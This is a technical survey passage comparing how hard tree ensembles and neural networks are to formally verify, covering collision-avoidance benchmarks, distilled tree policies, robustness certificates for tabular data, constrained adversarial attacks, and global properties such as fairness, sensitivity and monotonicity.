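Verification is NP-complete for both kinds of model, so the claim that tree ensembles are easier to verify must rest on running times for real models. A fair test would use an ensemble and a network trained to about the same accuracy on the same inputs, and check both for the same property on the same computer. Few studies come close to this. In an early paper on VoTE, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani regretted that no established benchmark compared different kinds of model on both accuracy and verification. That still seems to be true in late 2026. All 30 benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues list for the yearly competition are neural networks, and tree verifiers appear to have no competition of their own.

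Matching the accuracy isn't quite enough either, because two models can compute the same function and still differ in how hard they are to verify. One of the competition's benchmarks uses a program called Relusplitter, which makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it so that its outputs stay the same but more of its ReLUs are unstable. Running times therefore apply to particular trained models, and one model that is slow to verify is weak evidence about all models of its kind.

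### Tree ensembles for aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu, an early prototype of a collision avoidance system for aircraft, gives one of five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. Its developers computed a very large table that scores each advisory in each situation. Other researchers then compressed the table into 45 small networks, each covering a different part of the input space. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks in 2017, and researchers have tested verifiers on them ever since.

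In 2021, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained boosted ensembles for the same job and checked them against the same ten properties. The original training data isn't public, so they used the networks as teachers:

1. They drew two million random inputs from each network's part of the input space and recorded the network's advisory for each.
2. The networks themselves break some of the properties. Whenever a recorded advisory broke one, the researchers replaced that example with a new one.
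3. For each network, they trained an ensemble of 200 trees of depth 10 on half of the examples. On the other half, every ensemble agreed with its network more than 95% of the time.
4. They ran VoTE on a single processor core, checking each property on the ensembles it applied to.

| Property | Ensembles that passed | Ensembles that failed | Average time per ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0 | about 1 s |
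| 2 | 36 | 4 | about 1 s |
| 3 | 42 | 0 | about 1 s |
| 4 | 42 | 0 | about 1 s |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | about 1 s |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | about 1 s |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | about 30 s |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 634 s |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | about 1 s |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | about 1 s |

VoTE found violations in seven of the 175 checks, even though no training example broke a property. Each ensemble was trained on a million examples, which in five dimensions are only about as dense as a grid with 16 values per feature, and nothing in the training made the ensembles respect the properties between those examples. Cleaning the data therefore did not remove the need to check the model. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani also point out that the ten properties are only sanity checks, so an ensemble that passed all of them would still lack a complete safety argument.

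When the properties were new, checking the networks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. Network verifiers have improved a lot since then, and the best ones now handle small networks with few inputs with little difficulty, so comparing those early times with one second per ensemble overstates the advantage of trees. The 2026 competition included 186 checks on the original networks, with a limit of 116 seconds for each, according to Ladner and colleagues. VoTE's proof of property 8 took more than five times that limit.

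This doesn't show that the networks are now easier to verify. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and a GPU, while VoTE ran on one core, and VoTE's times are five years old. The ensembles are also much larger than the networks. They were produced with the CatBoost library, which repeats the same test across each level of a tree, as Ranzato and Zanella note, so a tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves. With five scores per leaf, each ensemble stores about a million numbers, while each network has 13,000 parameters.

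Even with so many numbers, the ensembles only approximate the networks. This is partly because the experiment treated the networks' outputs as correct, which favours networks. Trees trained on the original cost table might have compared better. Still, with so few inputs and neurons, verifiers can usually check either kind of model within minutes, so ease of verification is little reason to prefer trees.

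### Policies that imitate neural networks

Jain and colleagues came closer to a fair test. They verified tree policies and the neural policies those trees had learned from, for the same safety property and on the same type of machine, with limits of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. To determine which actions a policy can choose, their method uses Veritas for trees and Marabou, an SMT solver built for neural networks, for networks.

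The experiments covered four kinds of task:

- **Blocksworld** and **Transport** are planning problems about stacking blocks and delivering packages by truck.
- **Beluga** comes from a logistics problem at Airbus. Aircraft parts arrive by plane and have to go to a factory, often in a different order, so some must wait on racks. A situation is unsafe if every rack is full.
- **Turtlebot** is a small robot that steers by distance sensors. The question is whether it ever drives into an obstacle that starts a given number of steps away.

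For the planning tasks, Jain and colleagues ran each neural policy from 5,000 random starting situations and trained forests and boosted models on its choices. For the robot, they used a million random situations. The ensembles had 5 to 30 trees of depth 4 to 15, and the researchers kept the best forest and the best boosted model for each teacher. In the planning tasks, these ensembles nearly always picked the same action as their teachers and reached the goal about as often, though Beluga was sometimes harder to learn.

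The tree policies in the planning tasks were faster to verify than their neural teachers in every comparison but one, often by orders of magnitude. In several cases the method proved a tree policy safe, sometimes within seconds, but timed out after 12 hours on the teacher. The exception was a boosted policy for Transport, whose teacher had only 16 neurons in each hidden layer. Small networks can be quick to verify, so there was less time to save by using trees.

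Some of this advantage comes from Veritas. When Jain and colleagues verified the same tree policies with the general solvers Z3 and Gurobi instead, verification took at least ten times as long, except on the smallest Blocksworld problems, where Gurobi was about as fast. But trees also seem to be easier for general tools. The researchers translated whole problems into the language of nuXmv, a program for verifying ordinary hardware and software designs. For tree policies, nuXmv solved many of the planning problems, and some of its methods were faster than the Veritas approach on Beluga and on one version of Transport. For neural policies, its only success was finding unsafe paths in Transport.

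A better solver might still narrow the gap for networks. Neither the 2025 ranking by Kaulen and colleagues nor the 2026 ranking included Marabou. Verifying a whole policy also requires thousands of separate queries about groups of situations, so a small difference in time per query can add up to a large one.

A tree policy can also differ from its teacher in situations that matter for safety. One of the Turtlebot teachers was unsafe, but the trees that learned from it were safe. In the last step before the wall, the trees turned but the network drove on. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence, since nothing in the training encouraged it. The running times for this teacher therefore compare two different tasks, finding a crash for the network and proving that none can happen for the trees.

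The researchers hypothesize that trees often offer a better trade-off between quality and verifiability than neural networks on problems small enough for full verification. They left out a sliding-tile puzzle from earlier work because neither kind of model learned to solve it.

### The gap between one tree ensemble and another

The type of ensemble can matter as much as the choice between trees and networks. The clearest measurements come from a dispute between the developers of VoTE and Silva. Ranzato and Zanella tested both tools on ensembles trained to recognise handwritten digits and found Silva faster overall. For example, Silva took 147 seconds on 100 boosted trees of depth 10, while VoTE took 974. But they had trained separate models for each tool, and on the largest models only Silva had a time limit for each image.

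Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani repeated the test with identical models and limits. Because the tools use different file formats, the researchers wrote a converter and checked that translating each model back gave the original. This time VoTE was usually faster. Each team had found its own tool to be better, a result that would be harder to get with a shared benchmark.

The table gives the results of the second test. Each pixel could change by up to 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the tools had a limit of 60 seconds per image. The times are totals for the whole test set on one processor core.

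| Model | Trees | Depth | VoTE, time | Silva, time | VoTE, unsolved images | Silva, unsolved images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 25 | 5 | 3 s | 7 s | 0 | 0 |
| Random forest | 25 | 10 | 21 s | 51 s | 0 | 0 |
| Random forest | 50 | 5 | 1,234 s | 1,680 s | 6 | 9 |
| Random forest | 50 | 10 | 4,101 s | 6,664 s | 20 | 33 |
| Random forest | 75 | 5 | 7,860 s | 9,710 s | 84 | 91 |
| Boosted | 50 | 10 | 2 s | 2 s | 0 | 0 |
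| Boosted | 75 | 10 | 8 s | 10 s | 0 | 0 |
| Boosted | 100 | 10 | 83 s | 136 s | 0 | 0 |
| Boosted | 150 | 10 | 6,795 s | 7,745 s | 68 | 73 |

Adding trees affects running time much more than the choice of tool does. Tripling a forest from 25 to 75 trees of depth 5 made VoTE about 2,600 times slower. Boosted models slowed down similarly at a larger size, between 100 and 150 trees. Only 84 images reached the 60-second limit unsolved on VoTE's largest forest, but they took up nearly two thirds of the total time.

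Boosted models may have scaled further because they may have had fewer output configurations to search. In the earlier VoTE paper, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani counted these configurations for models that predict vehicle collisions from six features. Boosted ensembles had far fewer than forests with the same depth and number of trees, so VoTE had less to search.

Verification time also differs greatly between models of similar accuracy. A forest of 20 trees with depth 15 was 93.0% accurate, and VoTE took 273 seconds to check its robustness on 3,000 test inputs. A boosted model of 20 trees with depth 5 was 93.4% accurate, and the same check took one second.

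Changing only the training data can slow verification too. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani retrained their largest forest on data with random noise added, hoping to make the forest more robust. Verified accuracy rose from 29.6% to 32.7%, but measuring it took almost 15 hours instead of 42 minutes. In the forests trained without noise, many branches had stopped growing before the maximum depth. Training with noise produced longer branches, which gave VoTE more combinations of leaves to examine.

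Boosted models aren't always easier to verify, though. Ranzato and Zanella also ran Silva on a dataset with 48 measurements of an electric drive, letting each one change by 1% of its range. A forest of 20 trees with depth 10 was 99.6% accurate, and Silva checked 10,000 inputs in 20 seconds. A boosted model of 30 trees with depth 7 was 99.1% accurate and took almost seven hours. Again, a few inputs took much longer than the rest. Silva finished 99% of the inputs within 30 seconds each, but the slowest took nearly 14 minutes.

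Ranzato and Zanella suggest that CatBoost's trees, which use the same test across each level, have more leaves that an altered input can reach. This can't be the whole explanation, because CatBoost also produced the boosted digit models, which were quick to verify. Verification time probably depends on how many of a model's thresholds lie close enough to an input for the allowed change to cross them. In the first digit test, over 90% of images were robust with the boosted models, compared with 16% to 30% with the forests, so a change of one brightness level probably crossed few thresholds that mattered in the boosted models.

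### Few inputs and many inputs

The number of features affects trees mainly when a verifier has to search the whole input space. With the six collision features, the number of output configurations grew exponentially as Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani added trees, but each new tree added proportionally less. The trees kept testing the same few features, so more and more combinations of leaves had contradictory conditions.

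With the 784 pixels of a digit image, they saw no such slowdown. VoTE listed every configuration of four trees of depth 10, but had not finished with five trees after 72 hours. Trees trained on that many features rarely test the same ones, so most combinations are possible.

Verification is much easier within a norm ball, because most thresholds lie outside it and most trees can then reach only a few leaves. This is why VoTE and Silva could check 100 boosted trees on digit images in a couple of minutes, and why Veritas needed only seconds per image to compute approximate radii. Hundreds of features are therefore not an obstacle in themselves if the allowed changes are small.

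Verification time also depends on the property being checked. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used VoTE to check that every predicted probability lies between 0 and 1. For forests, this took a fraction of a second because a quick bound, computed by adding up each tree's extreme leaves, was enough. Softmax guarantees this range for boosted models, but the quick bound was too loose to prove it. The full search took up to 8,750 seconds on the boosted collision models and was infeasible on the boosted digit models. In the robustness checks on the same data, however, forests took longer than boosted models.

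Nobody seems to have compared trees and networks of equal accuracy on the same property for a typical table with a few dozen columns. Separate results suggest that verification can be quick for both. Silva took an average of 0.15 seconds per input for forests of 35 trees on the drive data, even at depth 15 or 20. The safeNLP networks, with 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 neurons, are among the small networks that the best verifiers now handle well. Ladner and colleagues give a limit of 20 seconds for each safeNLP case.

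The case for trees is strongest where a proof needs many linked checks, as with Jain's policies, and where a few dozen trees can replace a network too large to verify. Trees offer no clear advantage over a small network for a single robustness check, and a random forest of only 75 trees can be harder to verify.

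## What a norm-ball certificate means for tabular data

A robustness proof covers every input in a norm ball, so its value depends on whether the ball contains the changes that could really happen. Researchers took the norm ball from work on images, where every pixel measures brightness on the same scale and people rarely notice if each one changes very slightly. In a table, by contrast, one column may hold years, another euros and a third a type of housing. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) add in *FraudBench* that some changes make a financial record invalid, so a bank could reject it before it reached the model.

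If the ball includes impossible inputs, the verifier may return a counterexample that could never occur. A successful proof is still valid for all the possible inputs in the ball. Leaving plausible changes out of the ball is more dangerous, because a model can pass the check even though an ordinary change to the input would change its prediction.

### The radius depends on units and scaling

The toy person aged 32, with height 175 cm and BMI 20, has a radius of 8, because the answer changes at age 40. If the table gives height in metres, the height threshold of 200 becomes 2, and the person is 0.25 away from it. The radius falls from 8 to 0.25, although the model's answer for each person is unchanged.

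To put features on a common footing, researchers often use min-max scaling, which subtracts a feature's smallest value and divides by its range. Every feature then runs from 0 to 1. If feature $t$ has range $s_t$ and a gap of $\epsilon_t$ to a box $B$ with a different class, the radius becomes:

$$r^* = \min_{B}\ \max_t\ \frac{\epsilon_t(x, B)}{s_t}$$

The ranges used to scale the features determine how many euros count as the same distance as one year, but they come from the data, not from knowledge of likely errors. One extreme value can change them. If incomes run from 0 to 200,000 euros, a distance of 0.01 means 2,000 euros. Adding one person who earns 10 million euros raises that to 100,000 euros.

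Taking logarithms changes the distances in another way. It has almost no effect on ordinary tree training, because logarithms keep incomes in the same order and training chooses a test by which rows fall on each side of the threshold. The threshold may move slightly. For example, the midpoint between 40,000 and 50,000 is 45,000 on a linear scale and about 44,721 on a logarithmic one.

Suppose a lender's model approves applicants who earn at least 20,000 but less than 500,000 euros, and refers everyone else to a member of staff. Incomes in the data run from 10,000 to 1 million, and the lender scales either the incomes or their logarithms to run from 0 to 1. Two approved applicants then have these radii:

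| Income | Nearest threshold | Radius, linear scale | Radius, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 20,000 | 0.005 | 0.048 |
| 480,000 | 500,000 | 0.020 | 0.009 |

At a distance of 0.01, the first applicant is robust only on the logarithmic scale, and the second only on the linear one. The linear ball covers changes of up to 9,900 euros for every applicant, while the logarithmic ball covers changes of just under 5%. Either scale could be appropriate, depending on the errors the lender expects. Preprocessing alone can raise or lower verified accuracy, so the figure means little unless the reader knows the scaling.

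Feature scaling also affects comparisons between trees and networks. Zeng and colleagues standardise numerical features, so a distance of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation. With min-max scaling, it is a tenth of the feature's range, which is usually much more. Rescaling can also change what a network learns, so its effect on distances is harder to isolate for networks than for trees.

### Changing a category

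Tables often store a category as one 0-or-1 column per option, which is called one-hot encoding. A tree can test whether such a column's value is below 0.5, as Devos and colleagues describe. In a ball with a radius below 0.5, no column can cross that threshold, so the proof covers no change of category. A model that decided loans purely by type of housing would be robust at radius 0.4 for every applicant, even if switching from "rents" to "owns" reversed the decision.

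Above 0.5, each column can cross its threshold independently. With three options there are eight combinations of yes and no, but only three of them are valid. The other five have several categories or none. Take an ensemble of two trees:

- Tree 1 gives −1 if the applicant rents, and 2 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives −1 if the applicant owns, and 2 otherwise.

Renters and owners both score 1, and people who live rent-free score 4, so every real applicant gets a "yes". But at a distance of 0.6, a verifier finds an applicant who both rents and owns, scores −2, and gets a "no". Requiring exactly one housing column to be "yes" removes this counterexample.

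Small balls cause a further problem for networks. A tree treats 0.3 in a housing column as 0, but a network's output can change between 0 and 0.3. A network can therefore fail a check because of a fractional value in a categorical column, even when the ball is too small for that column to affect a tree's output.

*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) instead limits how many categorical features may change, and lets each of those take any valid value. Each categorical feature contributes separately to the ensemble's score, so the program finds the most harmful value for each feature and adds up the largest effects.

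The tests used the Adult dataset, which has eight categorical features, and a credit dataset with seven. The table shows balanced certified accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, with all numerical features held fixed.

| Categorical features that may change | Adult | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.5% | 74.1% |
| 1 | 66.0% | 52.7% |
| 2 | 51.4% | 29.3% |
| 3 | 36.7% | 13.6% |

A norm ball with a radius below 0.5 would miss this entire loss. The method doesn't handle arbitrary ensembles of deeper trees, though.

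### Whole numbers, fixed features and linked features

Someone can have two or three earlier loans, but not 2.5. If one tree tests whether the number of loans is below 2.4 and another whether it is below 2.6, a verifier may return a counterexample at 2.5. Moving both thresholds to 3 removes the gap between them without changing the trees' output for any whole number. A neural network has no such thresholds, so its verifier has to restrict the input to whole numbers, for example with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP).

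Other features can't change, or can change in only one direction. The toy person aged 60 has a radius of 20 because the answer becomes "yes" below age 40. But age can only rise, and from 60 upward the answer stays "no" at any height and BMI. Zeng and colleagues note that borrowers can influence the income they report and the amount they request, but can't edit a credit bureau's records.

Some features must also move together. In the loan data that Zeng and colleagues use, the monthly instalment follows from the loan amount $L$, the monthly interest rate $r$ and the number of months $t$:

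$$\text{instalment} = \frac{L\,r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t-1}$$

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months costs about 332 a month. If the amount rises to 11,000, the instalment must rise to about 365. A norm ball also includes records in which the loan grows while the instalment shrinks.

Running an ordinary attack and discarding the impossible counterexamples can miss most of the valid ones. When Zeng and colleagues tried this on a neural network that predicts loan defaults, it left an average of 3.7 valid records that changed the prediction. They then built the rules into the attack, so that it recalculated the instalment after every step and altered only fields that a borrower can influence. This version found an average of 2,832 such records at the same distance.

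Restricting the attacker had the opposite effect on a dataset of online payments. An attack that kept the categories valid found 94 successful records on average, but only four when it also had to leave unchanged the fields that a fraudster can't control. The network seems to have relied mostly on those fields, which gave it some protection that an ordinary norm ball would not reveal.

### What a very small radius means

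In the 2021 tests of Veritas, the exact radius averaged 0.00796 on covtype, the forest dataset, and 0.00183 on higgs, the particle physics dataset. Devos and colleagues had scaled each feature in both datasets to run from 0 to 1, so these distances are about 0.8% and 0.2% of a feature's range. A radius of 0.00796 is about 16 metres for a feature that spans 2,000 metres, and about 8,000 euros for incomes that span a million euros.

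The radii are this small partly because a large ensemble has many thresholds. If the trees test a scaled feature at 1,000 evenly spaced points, almost every value lies within 0.0005 of a threshold. Crossing one threshold usually changes the ensemble's total only a little, but in an L-infinity ball all features can cross thresholds at once, each in the most harmful direction.

The radius is the distance to the nearest combination of feature values that changes the prediction, however unlikely that combination is. Suppose the prediction changes only if ten features each fall within a particular tenth of their allowed interval. If the errors are independent and uniform over those intervals, they produce this combination about once in ten billion draws, but an attacker can search for it.

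Some fragility is unavoidable. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, give the example of a university that admits students above a certain grade, so that two applicants with almost identical grades can get different answers. To separate such cases from likely mistakes, they compared a boosted model's robustness violations with its training data. The model came from the ijcnn1 dataset, and a verifier had found violations around 258 of 2,200 test inputs:

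- In 35 cases, nearby training examples had different labels, so a change of prediction was reasonable.
- In 137 cases, all the nearby training examples had the same label, which suggests an error in the model.
- In 86 cases, there were too few nearby examples to tell.

Fragility can therefore matter even when nobody is attacking the model. Chandra and colleagues also trained an XGBoost model to predict whether a breast lump is malignant. With the other features fixed at particular values, a slight increase in one measure of cell deformity made the predicted risk drop sharply, and a further slight increase made it jump back up. Three oncologists independently confirmed this was an anomaly. If a real patient had such values, two measurements of the same sample could lead to different diagnoses.

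### Rounding and sensor noise

The norm ball is often a good model of small measurement errors. *Beyond Robustness*, by Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, describes the L-infinity norm as representing "weak corruptions of all the features", which fits a set of slightly inaccurate sensors. If a robot's distance sensors are accurate to within 1 centimetre and a verifier proves a radius of 2 centimetres, sensor error can't change the robot's action. The proof holds even if the errors are related, as when a badly calibrated instrument shifts every reading the same way.

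A norm ball describes rounding error just as well, provided that each feature has its own limit. If a clinic rounds height to the nearest centimetre and temperature to the nearest tenth of a degree, the true values lie within 0.5 centimetres and 0.05 degrees of the recorded ones. A proof that the decision is the same for all combinations of values within those limits shows that rounding didn't affect it.

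A norm ball is a poor model of larger mistakes. Typing an extra zero turns an income of 25,000 into 250,000, and ticking the wrong box changes a category. A ball large enough to include such errors would also include a huge number of implausible records.

### Describing realistic changes to a verifier

Giving each feature its own limit is the simplest improvement on a single radius. The region is still a box, so Veritas, VoTE and Silva can handle it without a new algorithm. An interval of zero width fixes a feature, and a one-sided interval lets a feature such as age rise but not fall. Bound propagation for networks only needs to replace $\epsilon \sum_i |a_i|$ with $\sum_i \epsilon_i |a_i|$ in the formula for the largest value of a weighted sum, where $\epsilon_i$ is the limit for feature $i$.

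These limits can reflect how hard each feature is to manipulate. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) groups features by the cost of changing them and gives the cheaper ones wider intervals. But separate limits still let an attacker change everything at once. Calzavara and colleagues therefore add a total budget $b$. Each feature $f$ has a cost $c_f$ and an interval of possible changes, and the attacker can alter any set of features $F$ that satisfies:

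$$\sum_{f \in F} c_f \le b$$

With a budget of 3, for instance, an applicant might use 2 to misstate an income and 1 to misstate a loan's purpose, but couldn't also forge an employment record. The verifier records how much of the budget an attacker must use to reach each leaf. It is sound but incomplete. The released program handles single trees and ensembles that decide by majority vote.

Rules that link features need a more flexible verifier. Veritas can enforce them directly for two-class models, but not for multiclass models. MILP can handle any linear rule, for both trees and ReLU networks. The instalment formula is not linear in general, but if the interest rate and the number of months are fixed, the instalment is proportional to the loan amount. SMT solvers such as Z3 can handle more complicated formulas, though they may be slow.

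The L1 norm limits the sum of all changes, so an attacker can't make the largest allowed change to every feature. But it still adds changes in years to changes in euros, so the result depends on scaling just as much. Verification is also harder under the L1 norm, although Calzavara and colleagues give an algorithm that is fast in practice for large-spread boosted ensembles.

### How trees and networks fare under realistic attacks

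Recent benchmarks for tabular data apply many of these rules, but they use attacks instead of proofs. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested five neural architectures on datasets with 7 to 360 rules. For networks with standard training, robustness to attacks that ignored the rules didn't predict robustness to attacks that obeyed them. Someone who ranks models using plain norm balls may therefore choose the wrong one.

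Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) included trees in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, which used rule-abiding attacks on three datasets covering loan applications, phishing addresses and survival in intensive care. The table shows the share of inputs in the attacked class that each model classified correctly before and after the attack. STG and TabNet are neural networks designed for tables, and TabPFNv2 is a large network pretrained on synthetic tables.

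| Model | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |
| TabNet | 67.5% → 0.3% | 93.4% → 9.1% | 79.7% → 5.5% |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |

STG was the most robust model on all three datasets, and the random forest came second on two of them. On the intensive-care data, both tree models did worse than four of the five specialised networks. The differences within each family are larger than any consistent difference between trees and networks. The comparison may favour trees, because half of the combined attack relies on gradients, which trees don't have.

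Zeng and colleagues found that the robustness ranking of models can depend on how a test treats impossible records. When the test counted all altered records in the online payment data, a neural network was the most robust of three models and XGBoost the least. Discarding the impossible records reversed the order. Because discarding records can also hide valid attacks, neither ranking shows which model is safer.

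Tree ensembles can be fragile even when every altered record is valid. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to the verifier Silva) tested attacks on a CatBoost model that detects network intrusions. An attack designed for tables, which kept the records valid throughout, changed 89.2% of the predictions. An attack designed for images changed 81.8%, mostly with invalid records. Correcting the categories and whole numbers afterwards reduced this to 42.9%.

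## Properties of the whole input space

A robustness proof covers one norm ball, so even a verified accuracy of 100% leaves most of the input space unchecked. Suppose a test set for the toy ensemble contains only people aged 20 to 30 who are 150 to 190 centimetres tall, all of whom get a "yes". A verifier can prove that each answer is robust to changes of up to 5. These proofs would still hold if the model's answers changed for everyone taller than 195 centimetres.

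In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues propose a measure called resilience as a partial remedy. A model is resilient at a test input if it is robust there and at every other input in a chosen neighbourhood, which represents similar inputs that the test set could have contained instead. They verify resilience by combining an ordinary robustness check with an analysis that needs no test data and identifies parts of the input space where an attacker can't change the prediction. If the attack and the neighbourhood are both L-infinity balls, with radii $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, resilience is the same as robustness at distance $\epsilon + \delta$. Resilience therefore extends each proof somewhat, but still doesn't cover inputs far from the test data.

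### Rules about one input and rules about two

Some global properties, such as Kumar's groundwater rule and the ACAS Xu properties, concern one input at a time. A verifier can check such a property the way it checks robustness, by searching for a single input with a forbidden output, but over a much larger region.

Other properties compare the model's outputs for two inputs, $x$ and $x'$:

| Property | How the two inputs may differ | What the property requires |
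|---|---|---|
| Global robustness | Every feature $i$, by at most $\epsilon_i$ | The same class |
| Insensitivity to a set of features | Only those features, by any amount | The same class |
| Individual fairness | Only protected attributes, such as sex or race | The same class |
| Monotonicity in feature $i$ | Only feature $i$, with $x_i \le x'_i$ | An output for $x'$ at least as high as for $x$ |

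Individual fairness is thus insensitivity to protected attributes. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, caution that this is only one of many competing definitions of fairness. A model that never tests sex automatically satisfies this definition for sex, even if it relies on an occupation that mostly women have. Devos and colleagues' definition for Veritas also lets the two people being compared differ in such a proxy variable.

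To check a two-input property, a verifier can use two copies of the model, as Veritas does, and force the two inputs to agree wherever the property requires. For sensitivity to a set of features $F$, Ahmad and colleagues search for:

$$x_j = x'_j \ \text{ for all } j \notin F, \qquad \sum_m t_m(x) \ge \delta, \qquad \sum_m t_m(x') \le -\delta$$

The threshold $\delta$ excludes pairs in which the model barely changes its prediction. For a boosted model, setting $\delta = \ln\frac{0.5+p}{0.5-p}$ requires a predicted probability of at least $0.5+p$ for one input and at most $0.5-p$ for the other. With $p = 0.15$, these bounds are 65% and 35%. If no such pair exists, the model passes the check for the whole input space.

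The toy ensemble's predicted class is sensitive to height but not to BMI. Changing BMI alone can change the score by up to 23 points, for instance from −20 to −43, but never changes the class. The largest difference between two outputs, which Veritas searches for, therefore doesn't by itself show whether a feature can change the class.

### Why global robustness needs a confidence threshold

A definition of global robustness has to exempt inputs near a decision boundary, because otherwise no classifier whose decision depends on a continuous feature could satisfy it.

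Anagha Athavale and colleagues addressed this problem for neural networks in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024). They apply the requirement only to inputs that the model classifies with enough confidence. With $\mathrm{conf}(x)$ as the probability of the predicted class, *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* gives the definition as:

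$$\forall x, x':\quad |x_i - x'_i| \le \epsilon_i \text{ for all } i \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{conf}(x) > \kappa \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \text{class}(x) = \text{class}(x')$$

The matching definition of fairness lets protected attributes change freely and the other features change by up to $\epsilon_i$. It can therefore compare a man and a woman whose incomes differ slightly.

The confidence threshold suits networks because their outputs change continuously. Suppose a network's score changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, and the permitted change to the input is 0.1. The score can then change by at most 1, so any input with a score above 1 keeps its class. A score of 1 corresponds to a probability of 73%, so this network is globally robust if $\kappa$ is 0.73 or higher.

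For tree ensembles, the threshold may not help. If the toy ensemble's sum is turned into a probability, as in boosting, the probability of a "yes" can be above 99.9% for someone just under 40 and below 0.1% for someone exactly 40. Even $\kappa = 0.99$ doesn't exclude this pair. Chandra and colleagues also describe tree ensembles as globally non-robust because of their jumps. A boosted model with hundreds of trees may change in smaller steps and so have low confidence near the border between classes, but this has to be checked for each model.

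### Sensitivity is hard even for one-test trees

Ahmad and colleagues proved that deciding sensitivity to a single feature is already NP-complete for trees of depth 3. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, showed that the problem is NP-hard even when every tree makes only one test. Local robustness under the L-infinity norm is easy to verify for such trees, so for them the global problem is harder than the local one.

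Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the whole numbers in a given set add up to a target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 11. Each number gets a tree that outputs either that number or 0, depending on a yes-or-no feature. One more tree outputs −11.5 or −10.5, depending on the feature under examination. If the first three trees output 3, 0 and 8, changing that last feature moves the total from −0.5 to 0.5 and changes the class. If their outputs add up to 10 or less, or to 12 or more, changing it leaves the total's sign the same.

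The program can't choose each feature's value separately, as it can in a local check, because the features that stay fixed must together bring the total close enough to zero for the last feature to matter. Varshney and colleagues also prove that the problem is easy for one-test trees if only a limited number of features must stay fixed. In their experiments on deeper trees, the search likewise became faster as they let more features vary, up to five.

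In practice, solvers can often handle models of useful size. Ahmad and colleagues built SensPB, a tool that expresses the search as sums of yes-or-no variables. It rounds the leaf values in whichever direction makes a pair easier to find. If it reports that there is no pair, that is therefore still a proof, but a pair it does report may fall slightly short of the confidence the user asked for.

On a boosted model of 80 trees for RNA data, SensPB took 8 seconds per feature on average, compared with 106 seconds for an SMT encoding and 346 seconds for Veritas. On a 100-tree model of depth 8 for the higgs data, SensPB averaged about 20 minutes and sometimes reached the one-hour limit, while Veritas found no solution. Comparing running times is somewhat unfair to Veritas because it had to find the largest difference, while SensPB could stop at the first suitable pair. But even after an hour on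 the RNA model, the best differences Veritas had found were still too small for five of the eight features.

Varshney and colleagues returned to MILP, using two copies of Kantchelian's encoding, and simplified the comparison. If the path to a leaf doesn't test any feature that may vary, either both inputs reach that leaf or neither does. In the toy ensemble, trees 1 and 2 don't test BMI, so their outputs cancel when only BMI changes, and the solver only has to look for the difference in tree 3.

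The paper's tool, SViM, finished each of the 1,290 checks on two-class models within an hour on one processor core. SensPB timed out on 205 of them and the plain MILP encoding on 153. SViM also completed all 538 checks on multiclass models, where the plain encoding timed out on 256. The 800-tree models had a maximum depth of 5 or 6, and the models of depth 8 had 60 trees, so no single model was as large as the abstract's phrase "up to 800 trees of depth 8" suggests.

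### Monotonicity and glitches

If no tree's output falls as a feature rises, the sum of the outputs doesn't fall either. The verifier can therefore test monotonicity quickly by checking each tree separately. The test is sound but incomplete, because a rise in one tree's output can offset a fall in another's. If any tree fails the test, the verifier has to search two copies of the whole ensemble.

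Monotonicity is often too strict a requirement, though. For example, a medical risk might be high for both very low and very high values of a measurement. Chandra and colleagues therefore look for sudden reversals, which they call glitches. In their example, a university rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65.

A glitch involves three inputs, $x^-$, $x$ and $x^+$, that differ only in one feature and appear in increasing order. The output must either fall and then rise, or rise and then fall. The magnitude of the glitch is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer inputs:

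$$\frac{\min\{|f(x)-f(x^-)|,\ |f(x)-f(x^+)|\}}{|x^+ - x^-|}$$

The toy ensemble has a glitch for people over 200 centimetres tall with a BMI below 28. Their score is −4 just before age 40, −20 from 40 to 49, and −1 from 50. The smaller of the two jumps is 16 points and the outer ages are just over 10 years apart, so the glitch's magnitude is almost 1.6 points per year. All three scores give the answer "no", so a check of the classes alone would miss the glitch.

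If a model's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, no glitch can exceed magnitude $L/2$. This limits glitches in smooth models, but a tree ensemble has no such $L$ because its output jumps. Finding glitches in tree ensembles is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4.

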